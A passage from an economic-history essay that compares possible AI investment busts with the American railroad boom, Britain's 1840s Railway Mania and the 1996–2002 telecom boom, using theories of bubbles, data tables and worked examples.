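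American railroads followed a similar pattern. From 1850 to 1860 the network grew from 9,021 miles to 30,626, and by the end of the decade railroads had taken much of the passenger traffic from canal boats and river steamers. Yet between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell 58.3% and other shares fell 33.9%. The beta of railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856.

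The railroad estimates are imprecise because each beta is estimated from only 36 months of returns. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroads, and the indexes leave out dividends. Other events contributed to the fall in 1857, including embezzlement at a large financial company and withdrawals of British money from American banks. Pástor and Veronesi also date the adoption of each technology partly by when beta peaked and prices stopped falling, so the match between adoption and share prices is less impressive than it looks.

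Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a more basic problem. Under the original paper's main assumptions, share prices rise and then fall only if firms must decide whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the discount rate jumps. If firms can adopt at any time, good news brings the expected adoption date forward gradually. The discount rate then rises too slowly to outweigh higher profits, and share prices never fall.

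Pástor and Veronesi also tested flexible adoption and reported a similar bubble, but in the ratio of market value to book value (the accounting value of a firm's capital). That ratio can fall while the share price rises if book value grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready did find bubbles under some extreme assumptions that they considered implausible, such as very fast changes in productivity.

Gutierrez and Ready also checked whether profits behaved as the theory predicts. Under the theory, share prices should fall while profitability is still improving, but in the dotcom crash both fell together. From October 2022 to December 2025, AI companies' share prices and profitability both rose. Gutierrez and Ready argue that if the theory were right, share prices should already have started to fall while profitability rose, since about 70% of firms in one survey were using AI. However, nobody can measure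 the expected date of full adoption, and a firm can use AI for some tasks without coming close to depending on it.

Even if the theory worked, it would explain only part of an AI bust. Pástor and Veronesi say their model has no implications for investment, because investors in the model put only a negligible amount into the technology while learning about it. The model therefore cannot explain a collapse in data-centre construction. They accept that firms overbuilt internet infrastructure in the 1990s and suggest irrationality may have contributed.

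### Fear of being left behind

People may rationally invest too much in a risky technology if they care how their wealth compares with that of others. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) model this in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*. Investors in the model care about relative wealth because they will compete with their peers for the same goods. As DeMarzo put it, "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich" (Stanford GSB, 2007). They therefore keep investing, possibly until the expected return is negative.

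Suppose everyone in a town has $100, and a house costs as much as the average neighbour has. An AI fund has a 45% chance of turning $100 into $150 and a 55% chance of turning it into $55, so on average it loses $2.25. If all the neighbours invest, a resident who also invests can afford one house either way. A resident who keeps the $100 can afford two-thirds of a house if the fund succeeds and 1.8 houses if it fails. A resident who mainly wants to be sure of affording a house will therefore invest, even though the fund loses money on average.

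In the model, overinvestment increases with risk because staying out is more dangerous when the technology is riskier. *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, by the same economists, reaches a similar result for financial assets. Investors crowd into risky securities even though the bubble is likely to burst. This explanation seems to fit employees in technology centres better than pension funds, because the employees compete for housing with colleagues paid in shares.

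Laboratory evidence supports the idea only in part. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Haruvy found larger bubbles when traders learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned the lowest. But Haruvy suggests that seeing others do better made traders feel they were losing, and so more willing to gamble, whereas DeMarzo and colleagues assume that traders calculate rationally.

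Investors can also follow one another because they think others know something they don't. In *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), investors combine their private information with what they infer from others' investment. A boom and bust occurs if early information is too favourable and the technology turns out to be unproductive. The theory fits a failed technology better than one that customers use more every year.

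### Buying in order to resell

Other economists think crashes require error or speculation. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), studied investors who overrate their own information and therefore disagree about what a share is worth. Those who think it is overpriced cannot easily bet against it. Buyers will pay extra for a share because they may be able to sell it later to someone more optimistic.

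For example, two groups of investors both value a share at $100 today. Next year each group will independently revise its estimate to $120 or $80, with equal probability. There is a 75% chance that at least one group will choose $120, so the expected resale price is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = $110. Ignoring the cost of waiting, both groups would pay up to $110 for a share they value at $100, and the extra $10 comes entirely from the chance that they will disagree next year.

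*Bubbles and Crashes* (Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why well-informed investors may let a share stay overpriced. They discover one after another that it is overpriced, but none knows how many others already know. The price collapses only when enough of them sell. Until then, each can earn more by holding on, as long as less rational buyers keep pushing the price up.

### Telling learning from speculation

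Behaviour that only one of the two kinds of theory predicts is better evidence in this dispute than a boom followed by a crash. Both kinds predict a boom and crash, so observing one cannot settle the dispute. Comparing prices with fundamental value cannot settle it either, because economists define that value in very different ways, as Doblas-Madrid and Lansing point out.

The clearest sign of speculation is a share price that is inconsistent with another price. In March 2000 the network-equipment maker 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. On the first day of trading, a 3Com share closed at about $82, although it entitled its owner to roughly one and a half Palm shares, worth over $140. No theory of Palm's future profits can explain this gap, since buyers could have got Palm shares for less by buying 3Com. But the gap proves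 only that one company's shares were mispriced, and those shares were difficult to bet against.

Trading patterns also help distinguish these theories. Scheinkman and Xiong's theory predicts heavy trading when shares are overpriced, because shares keep passing to whoever is most optimistic. Investors in the Zeira and Pástor–Veronesi models share the same beliefs, so they have much less reason to trade. Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory predicts that some professionals will knowingly hold overpriced shares. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares during the dotcom boom and sold many of them before prices fell.

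If investors are learning about market size, the crash should coincide with news about customers, such as unsold capacity or an unexpected end to growth. Speculators can sell without any such news. Pástor and Veronesi's theory is distinctive in predicting that prices fall after good news about profits while beta rises. Alphabet's fall after its October 2026 results does not fit that pattern, because the results fell short of expectations. Pástor and Veronesi doubt that theories based on investor psychology can explain rising beta.

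Barbarino and Jovanovic's theory also implies that the chance of a crash in the next period should tend to fall as a market grows without crashing. This is hard to reconcile with the higher crash rates that Greenwood, Shleifer and You found after larger price rises. The comparison is imperfect because their study compared different industries and measured price rises instead of market size. The study also found that average returns after those rises were ordinary, which fits theories with rational investors better.

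The evidence suggests that both uncertainty about market size and overpricing contributed to the telecom and internet crashes. Firms did not know how large these markets would become, and profits fell along with share prices, as they should when investors discover a market's limit. But the price of Palm shows that at least some investors paid more than any forecast of demand could justify.

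## British railways in the 1840s

During the Railway Mania, a boom in mid-1840s Britain, promoters started more than a thousand railway companies. Railway shares peaked in August 1845. By 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their value, but the railways' yearly receipts had doubled since 1845. Figures for building, traffic, dividends and share prices survive for the whole period, so the Mania is a good test of whether investment can collapse while customers keep buying more.

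### How promoters raised the money

People who wanted to build a railway formed a committee and published a prospectus that described the route and invited applications for shares. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how successful applicants paid a 10% deposit and received scrip. This certificate entitled its holder to shares if Parliament approved the line. The promoters needed an Act of Parliament because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. They submitted their plans each November, with a contract in which subscribers promised three-quarters of the capital. Committees of MPs then heard supporters and opponents.

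Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). The lines approved from 1844 to 1846 were almost four times as long as the network Britain had in 1843, which was 2,044 miles. Approvals then dropped to 1,354 miles in 1847, 371 in 1848 and 8 in 1850.

Most of the new companies sold partly paid shares, for which investors paid a deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Suppose a £20 share requires a £2 deposit, leaving £18 to pay. If investors expect the fully paid share to be worth £22, the partly paid share trades at £4, so a 10% rise in the value of the railway has doubled the subscriber's money. If they expect it to be worth £18, the partly paid share is worth nothing.

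Campbell (2010) calculated in *Bubbles and Leverage* that new railway shares in 1845 beat the railway index by an average of 107% on their first day of trading. If subscribers had paid in full at the start, their gain would have been about 7%. At the end of that year, 186 new railway companies were on the London Stock Exchange. Their shareholders had agreed to provide £158 million but had paid £15.6 million, enough to build only 18 or 19 of the railways. They still owed £142 million, over a quarter of Britain's yearly gross domestic product (GDP).

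Companies called for much of this money between 1846 and 1848. In the week of a call, a company's shares did on average 9.7% worse than railway shares in general, probably because investors sold some shares to pay for others. Over five weeks the gap was only 4.7%, so part of the fall was temporary. Shareholders who did not pay could lose their shares or face a lawsuit. Campbell found that shareholders were more likely to default when a share was worth less than the next instalment.

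### Lines built against rivals

Established railways did most of the expanding. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that these railways promoted new routes and merged with other companies to protect their positions, and that their shareholders might have done worse if the railways had not expanded.

Suppose a railway could spend £600,000 on a branch that would earn a profit of £12,000 a year, a return of only 2%. If it doesn't build the branch, a rival will build one that takes £30,000 a year of profit from the railway's main line. The railway therefore counts the branch as worth £42,000 a year, a return of 7%. But £30,000 of this is profit the industry was already earning.

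McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, disputes the defensive account and argues that the established railways began the expansion. If so, they helped create the threat they were defending against. In both accounts, companies that already knew the business built most of the lines, so inexperienced newcomers cannot have been the main cause of the overbuilding.

Rival railways also fought in Parliament. The vice-chairman of a competing railway accused the proposed London and York line of inventing subscribers, but an inquiry found that only four of 1,101 names were fictitious.

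Companies that entered later usually earned less. In 1849, a committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that the lines it had obtained before the Mania were yielding 7%, those authorised in 1845 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the newest lines had had little time to attract traffic, but investors had clearly paid for more than one line to carry many of the same passengers, as in overbidding.

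The historian Mark Casson estimates that a better-planned network could have served Britain just before the First World War with 25–35% less track and cost. In *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, Odlyzko traces much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s, but also asks how much of it came from being first to build with an immature technology. Rivalry may therefore explain only part of the waste.

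### What fell and what kept rising

The table uses Odlyzko's figures for the United Kingdom. Passenger and goods receipts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

| Year | Miles open | Investment (£m) | Investment as % of GDP | Passenger receipts (£m) | Goods receipts (£m) | Total receipts (£m) | Receipts per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
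| 1844 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 6,032 | 24.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2,090 |

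Railway investment fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850, while total receipts rose by 51%. Receipts rose even though consumer prices fell by more than a quarter and GDP fell by 12%. Customers were paying for more rail travel and freight each year while the companies cut back on building.

Total receipts grew by 61% between 1845 and 1848, but the network more than doubled, so receipts per mile fell by 27%. Part of this fall could be due to how mileage is counted, because a line that opens in December adds its full length to the year's mileage but only a few weeks of receipts. Dividing receipts by the average of each year's opening and closing mileage removes most of this distortion and still shows a 27% fall, though from 1846 to 1849. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives a different series, in which receipts per mile fell by 40% between 1845 and 1850. In the table's series, receipts per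 mile did not regain their 1845 level until 1856.

The largest companies had the same experience. Between 1843 and 1846, railways cut their fares, and third-class traffic on the ten largest lines nearly tripled, while second-class traffic rose by 68% and first-class by 33%. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that passenger receipts rose by 41% and mileage by only 25%. Between 1847 and 1850, total receipts on these lines rose by 44%, but mileage rose by 110%. The companies had to pay to run the extra track and divide their profits among more shares, so dividends per share fell.

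Campbell's index of established railways' share prices rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845. It dropped to about 1,400 by the end of November 1845, stayed near there through 1846, and then declined steadily to 734 at the end of 1850. Dividends followed with a delay, rising from 4.4% of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then falling to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

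Railway receipts grew by 22% in 1845 and 23% in 1846, their fastest rates of the decade, so slower growth in demand did not set off the first fall in share prices. In the autumn of 1845, potato blight and a poor harvest hurt the economy, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. Campbell thinks investors also revised their expectations when the November deadline for new plans revealed how much railway companies hoped to build. If he is right, investors learned how much capacity was coming before they knew how much of it customers would buy.

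The accelerator effect does not explain the timing of the later fall in investment either. Growth in receipts slowed to 12% in 1847, when investment peaked, and recovered to 17% in 1848, when investment fell by a quarter. Investment followed dividends more closely, since both peaked in 1847. This fits Tinbergen's view that firms respond more to profits than to growth in demand, although companies also had to finish lines that Parliament had approved years earlier.

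Pástor and Veronesi's theory of technological revolutions fits Britain less well than it seemed to fit America. The theory predicts that beta is highest when share prices are lowest. The average established railway's beta, measured against the shares of other companies, was about 2.5 in 1845 but 0.6 in 1850, when prices were lowest. Its beta did reach 2.5 in 1850 when measured against an index that included railways, but by then railways made up a large part of that index.

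### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the Mania, calls it a "collective hallucination" and argues that investors had enough information by mid-1846 to see that the railways as a whole could not pay the returns they hoped for. In October of that year, the writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey showing that the industry would earn low profits, but construction continued.

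By mid-1846, Parliament had approved enough lines to give Britain about 10,000 miles of railway by 1850–52. Promoters told investors to expect receipts of about £2,000 a mile on the new lines. At that rate, 8,000 new miles would have raised annual receipts from their 1845 level to £22 million. Reaching that by 1851 required growth of about 24% a year for six years. Receipts had just grown by 22% and were about to grow by 23%, so an investor who extended the trend would have found the promoters' forecast believable. Actual receipts in 1851 were £14.4 million.

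The case against investors is stronger if they expected the 20,000 miles or more that Odlyzko says they set out to build. At £2,000 for each new mile, the railways would have needed revenue of about £42 million a year, or 7% of GDP, compared with 1.3% in 1846. Economists had yet to define GDP, but some contemporaries had roughly correct estimates of the size of the economy. But Parliament never approved anything like 20,000 miles, and many of the shares investors bought in 1845 were in lines they could expect it to reject.

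Even the official forecasts promised only moderate profits. The table compares typical promises from Odlyzko's work with a rough estimate of what the expansion earned, based on the growth in capital, mileage and receipts between 1845 and 1850:

| | Promised | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per mile | £20,000 | £37,600 |
| Yearly receipts per mile | £2,000 | £1,580 |
| Running costs as a share of receipts | 40% | 50% |
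| Yearly return on capital | 6% | 2.1% |

The estimate is rough because some of the new capital went into unfinished lines, and some of the new receipts came from existing lines. Still, weak demand explains only part of the shortfall. If the lines had cost what their promoters promised, the same receipts and running costs would have produced a return of almost 4%, slightly more than government debt paid.

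Campbell, an economist at Queen's University Belfast, argues that railway investors reasoned soundly, though he does not defend their forecasts. In August 1845, investors paid about £32 for each pound of yearly dividends from an established railway and about £23 for each pound from other large companies. Current dividends alone did not justify railway share prices. But railway dividends kept rising for almost two years, and investors may have expected this.

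To test the idea, he compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks, allowing for differences in risk and size. Railway shares looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he also allowed for how dividends changed over the following two years, the shares did not look overpriced in any week. When he looked six years ahead instead, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks. He concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted.

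His test cannot show how investors formed their expectations, because it uses dividends that companies had not yet paid. It could also miss moderate overpricing, because it covers only about 40 companies in a typical week. Dividends were also a poor guide to profits. In an example from Odlyzko, a railway with 250 miles open pays dividends only on the capital for 150, because shares issued to build a new branch receive no dividends until the whole branch opens. The dividend per share is then about two-thirds higher than if it were spread over the capital for all 250 miles. Shareholders sometimes approved such accounting openly, and Odlyzko does not think fraud was the main cause of their losses.

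With Campbell's adjustment for the instalments still to come, the new companies' shares cost at most 18% more at their peak than the capital that shareholders would eventually pay in. At that price, a new railway would have needed to pay dividends of 5.3% on its capital to match the 4.5% dividend yield on other companies' shares, and prospectuses promised 7.9% on average. Odlyzko thinks investors dismissed official forecasts as too cautious, but these prices give little sign that they did. Investors seem to have paid a reasonable price for the promised profits, and they lost money mostly because they believed the promises.

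It is harder to say whether investors should have believed the sceptics. An earlier railway boom in the 1830s had also looked foolish at first, but its lines went on to pay good dividends, which made later warnings easier to ignore. Odlyzko considers his argument less conclusive for mid-1845, when share prices were near their peak, than for mid-1846. His evidence is therefore strongest against investors who kept railway share prices steady through 1846, after Parliament had approved far more lines and the first fall in prices had served as a warning.

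Many of the investors were experienced. Campbell and Turner studied the subscriber lists that Parliament printed and found that merchants provided 31% of the capital, while women and clergymen together provided 1.2%. At least 31% of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. Members of the committees that promoted new railways put up 18.5% of the capital for their own schemes, so they probably did not expect those schemes to fail.

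These figures understate the role of small investors. The second of the two lists left out anyone who had subscribed less than £2,000, which was twice what Charles Darwin lived on in a year. The lists also show the original subscribers, many of whom could have sold to less experienced people. Shareholder records of the Great Western Railway suggest that some of this happened. More merchants sold in time to make money than bought shares that lost money, while women were more likely than men to lose. But experience does not protect investors when nearly everyone in the industry gets a forecast wrong.

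### After the crash

In October 1848, several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Parliament had approved almost 9,800 miles of new line between 1844 and 1848, but by 1852 the network had grown by only about 5,300.

Companies finished many disappointing lines because they had already spent most of the money. Suppose a mile of track costs £30,000 and will earn a profit of £650 a year, a return of 2.2%. That is too low to justify starting the line. But if the company has already spent £25,000, spending the remaining £5,000 earns the full £650 a year, a return of 13%. This helps explain why the railways still spent as much in 1850 as they had in 1845.

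Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Someone who bought an average holding of established railways in August 1845 and reinvested the dividends had lost 44% by the end of 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland that had once reached £120 and were worth £20 in late 1849. According to Odlyzko, bondholders and owners of preference shares, who had first claim on profits, almost always did well.

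Mergers reduced the number of companies. The *Railway Times* listed 64 railways at the start of 1843, and only 25 of these or their successors remained at the end of 1850. Most companies founded during the Mania had also merged, leased out their lines or closed by then. Mergers could reduce competition between duplicate lines but not recover the cost of building those lines.

American railroads relied more on bonds than British railways did, and in 1873 their losses spread quickly to banks. A railway can cut its dividend and keep running, but it defaults if it misses an interest payment, and its lenders may then fail too. Jay Cooke & Company, a leading bank, was heavily committed to the Northern Pacific Railway and could not sell enough of the railway's bonds. The bank closed on 18 September, other banks failed, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Britain's railways also strained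 its financial system, though to a lesser degree. Calls on railway shares used up scarce cash during the financial crisis of 1847, and the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limits to supply more.

Britain kept the railways, and because track lasts far longer than an AI chip, traffic had time to catch up. The network reached 10,000 miles in 1859, seven or more years later than planned, and took in £24.4 million that year. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom in that decade, which added about as much track as the Mania had. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), Odlyzko and the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner doubt the common claim that the surviving network proves the Mania was worthwhile. Passengers and manufacturers gained from faster transport, but railway dividends barely returned to their pre-Mania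 level over the next two decades.

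## Telecoms, 1996 to 2002

Publicly traded American telecom companies raised capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002, according to Mark Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004). Shareholders in the American industry lost over $1 trillion, and *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) puts the worldwide loss at $4 trillion. Yet throughout the bust, use of long-distance calls, mobile phones and data services kept growing at double-digit rates.

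### The race to build national networks

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local telephone markets to new companies, which could lease lines cheaply from the established ones. It also replaced rules that varied by state with national ones. In *Beyond the Turmoil* (2003), Gerena quotes an article in which Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam argue that this made investors more confident and released a flood of cheap capital. In another 2003 article, Elise Couper, John Hejkal and Alexander Wolman documented how telecom share prices, investment and employment climbed in the late 1990s and then fell.

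Much of the money went into fibre-optic cable, which carries data as light through strands of glass. Long-haul carriers, whose cables connect cities, increased their spending more than any other part of the industry and later cut it the most. By about 2000, Chicago and Minneapolis each had 20 long-haul carriers, up from about five in 1990. In Washington, companies dug up the streets so often that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

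Doms compares this to a patent race, in which several firms duplicate the same work, each hoping to finish first. Shane Greenstein, an economist Gerena interviewed, blames carriers for trying to grow quickly without coordinating, each expecting huge demand. Noam describes overbidding when he writes that the carriers together expected unrealistically large shares of the long-distance market, although he does not add up the shares.

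### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Executives justified the building by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. In a post to a network operators' mailing list, Andrew Odlyzko, the mathematician who also studied the Railway Mania, associates the 100-day version with Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore of UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, made a similar claim to financial analysts in 2000 and said it proved that America's fibre supply could not possibly meet demand within a few years.

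Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, both researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was only doubling about once a year. The two rates produce very different results over three years:

A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows to about 12.6 times its original size in one year and about 2,000 times in three, compared with 8 times in three years if it doubles annually.

The first forecast implied that traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years, which takes 11 years if traffic doubles once a year. If the second forecast were correct, a network built for the first would be about 250 times too large after three years. No carrier built on that scale, but the first forecast made almost any expansion look cautious.

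The claim had been nearly true for a short time. Traffic on the internet's main American routes rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) calculated in *Growth of the Internet* that if traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive about 0.5% of that.

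Investors could have known this before the crash, because Coffman and Odlyzko first published their findings in 1998. Their employer, AT&T, may have had an interest in discouraging new competitors, but a joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey also put growth near 100% a year. The consulting firm RHK estimated 200%, which would multiply traffic by 27 in three years. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year, which would multiply traffic by 5 to 16 in three years. All these estimates imply far less than 2,000-fold growth over the same period.

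Statements by network operators could also mislead. In 1998 JANET, Britain's academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to America and reported that users were quickly filling it. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. Weekday utilisation in the busier direction had dropped from nearly 60% to about 35%.

Even an accurate traffic forecast would have been a poor guide to revenue. In late 2000, Americans' mobile calls amounted to about 1,500 terabytes a month, while the main internet routes carried 20,000 to 35,000. But mobile companies took in $49 billion that year, and internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. Mobile calls therefore brought in at least 26 times as much revenue per byte as internet traffic.

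### More data through the same cable

Carriers could add capacity without laying any cable. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light through one strand of fibre, and each colour carries its own stream of data. By 2000, the best equipment could send 160 streams of 2.5 gigabits a second, or 400 gigabits a second in total. Doms estimates that the capacity of such equipment had grown 115% a year since 1996, or about 21-fold. Later equipment raised each stream to 10 gigabits a second, so a strand could carry four times as much.

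National carriers roughly doubled the length of the routes they owned between 1996 and 2000. If they had fitted the best equipment throughout, their capacity would have grown about 40-fold, while internet traffic grew 13- to 23-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore doubted that even a yearly doubling of traffic would support the industry's spending plans. A carrier whose traffic doubles needs no new fiber strands if each existing strand can carry twice as much.

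Prices collapsed as the new capacity came into use. According to Gerena, a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. Because the price fell by about two-thirds each year, a carrier had to triple the capacity it sold to keep its revenue level, and one that only doubled it lost a third of its revenue. Noam reports that circuit prices in general fell 50–70% a year between 1998 and 2003. Carrying more data on an existing network costs very little, so carriers short of cash had reason to accept almost any price.

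The glut was mostly in long-haul networks. Local connections to homes remained slow, and a Virginia industry official told Gerena that broadband generally won no more than 10% of the market even in cities where it had been on sale for several years. Cheaper capacity between cities was of little use to a household with a slow modem.

### Dark fibre

Some carriers had more than 90% of their fibre unused, or "dark", meaning they had not attached the equipment that sends light through it. Digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it, so having 90% of their fibre dark does not mean they had wasted 90% of their money. Suppose a trench costs $60,000 a mile and 100 extra strands cost $5,000. Adding the strands later would cost $65,000, because the carrier would have to dig again. Ignoring interest, the carrier should lay them now if the chance of needing them is more than about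 8%. Doms makes the same argument without these figures, and concludes that having so much unused fibre does not prove that carriers were irrational.

Customers can also prefer connections with spare capacity. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link from America to Switzerland's academic network grew about 20-fold (88% a year), while the link's capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year). Odlyzko explains that people care more about fast responses than about using all of a link's capacity, just as they buy powerful computers and leave them idle most of the time.

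Some figures also exaggerate the surplus. A chart in Noam's *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy* shows transatlantic capacity rising sharply between 1998 and 2002 while use stays near the bottom. But the line for use is based on telephone calls, so it seems to leave out the internet traffic that many of the new cables were built to carry.

### Loans to customers and swapped capacity

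Equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to carriers that bought from them. The supplier could record a sale immediately but might not find out for years whether the customer could pay. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a new carrier that connected office buildings by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need to increase Lucent's reported revenue. Circular financing in AI creates a similar risk.

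Equipment suppliers' loans to telecom companies made demand for equipment look stronger during the boom and spread losses during the bust. InvestmentNews' *Dot-bombs rock economy, roil investors* reported that 29 telecom companies had defaulted on $21 billion of debt in 18 months and the failures were hurting hundreds of suppliers, including Nortel and Cisco.

Carriers also sold one another long-term rights to use their networks. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. The payments cancel out, and neither carrier gains a customer. But each records $100 million of revenue at once, while treating its purchase as capital expenditure and deducting only $5 million a year. Each therefore reports a profit of $95 million in the first year.

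Many swaps had a real purpose, since a carrier with cable in the west could use one to reach the east without digging. But stock-market analysts often judged carriers by their miles of fibre, so a swap could make two companies look larger without either building anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the carrier Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002. The case covered swaps as well as one-off sales of capacity and equipment. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges.

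### The bankruptcies

American telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001, according to Noam. Early estimates put the cost of Global Crossing's plan to connect continents with undersea cable at about $2.7 billion. When the company collapsed in January 2002, it had $7.6 billion of long-term debt and total liabilities of $14 billion, CNNMoney (2002) reported. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, weeks after revealing that it had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of running costs as capital expenditure. Credit-rating agencies had considered its bonds a fairly safe investment until May.

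In 2002, companies defaulted on a record $96.9 billion of American high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because they are riskier. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) attributes more than 52% of this to telecom and other communications companies, whose bondholders recovered on average less than 17 cents on the dollar. WorldCom accounted for much of the total. Excluding it, the industry's share was 31%. Bondholders nearly always did well after the Railway Mania, but telecom carriers had borrowed more heavily than the railways, and the price of what they sold had collapsed.

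Fraud made some of the losses worse but does not explain the bust. The Los Angeles Times described the most vulnerable companies as smaller carriers that had borrowed to lay fibre and lacked the customers to fill it. Williams Communications and 360networks were already bankrupt when the article appeared.

Demand did weaken in places. A former telecom executive told Knowledge at Wharton that failed internet companies had been large customers, and Datamation reported that customers delayed or cancelled orders in 2002. Demand could have fallen more widely even while use rose, because people may use more of something only because it has become cheaper. But internet traffic had also doubled yearly during most of the 1990s, when Coffman and Odlyzko say data prices were generally rising, so its growth did not depend on the price collapse.

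### Hogendorn's objection

In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2004) argues that carriers built much less than the size of their networks suggests. Many rented or swapped the right to use fibre or cable ducts along another company's route, so adding up their networks counts some routes several times. Hogendorn used company filings, press releases and maps to separate the miles that national carriers owned from those they shared. The table combines these mileage figures with Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimates. Revenue is for the whole American telecom industry, in 1995 dollars.

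| Year | Internet traffic in December (terabytes a month) | Telecom revenue ($bn) | Route miles, owned and shared | Route miles owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 206 | 104,000 | 101,000 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 220 | 135,000 | 115,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 230 | 190,000 | 140,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 247 | 281,000 | 175,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 259 | 355,000 | 200,000 |
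| 2001 | – | 261 | 396,000 | 211,000 |

National networks almost quadrupled in length between 1996 and 2001 if shared routes are counted, but the length of owned routes only doubled. In 2000, 17 companies had networks of more than 10,000 miles, but only seven owned that many. Global Crossing owned none of the 20,000 miles in its American network.

Sharing also increased the number of competitors. The industry was about as concentrated by owned mileage as one with four equal firms in 1996 and eight in 2001. The 2001 equivalent by total mileage was about 15. Hogendorn concludes that only the swaps and leases were excessive and blames the industry's losses on carriers' willingness to sell rights to so many rivals.

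Companies can leave a market more easily if they share a network than if they own one. In 2001 the Florida carrier EPIK cut its network from 11,500 miles to the 1,244 it owned. By contrast, bankrupt American railroads in the 19th century usually kept their track, shed some debt and carried on competing, so price wars continued.

Hogendorn also tested whether carriers expanded to discourage rivals from expanding. If they had, their decisions should not have depended on their existing market share or recent changes in it. He ran four versions of the test, with different definitions of a large expansion. Three versions were consistent with this strategy for total mileage, but only one was for owned mileage. The results are tentative because the larger sample had only 101 observations, each covering one company in one year.

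His figures correct a real double count, but they do not show that the networks could pay for themselves. Revenue grew by 27% between 1996 and 2001 while owned mileage doubled, so revenue per owned mile fell by 39%, much as receipts per mile had fallen on Britain's railways. This figure is rough because telecom revenue includes local and mobile calls that may never have used these routes, and mileage leaves out the equipment that multiplied what each strand could carry. When a company that rents fibre from another fails, the owner still has the cable and can rent it to someone else.

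Other economists have defended the construction for different reasons. Barbarino and Jovanovic, for example, modeled how firms learn the size of a market and concluded that telecom capacity had grown too slowly before 2000. But neither they nor Hogendorn showed that carriers could have repaid their debts.

### Traffic, prices and owners after 2002

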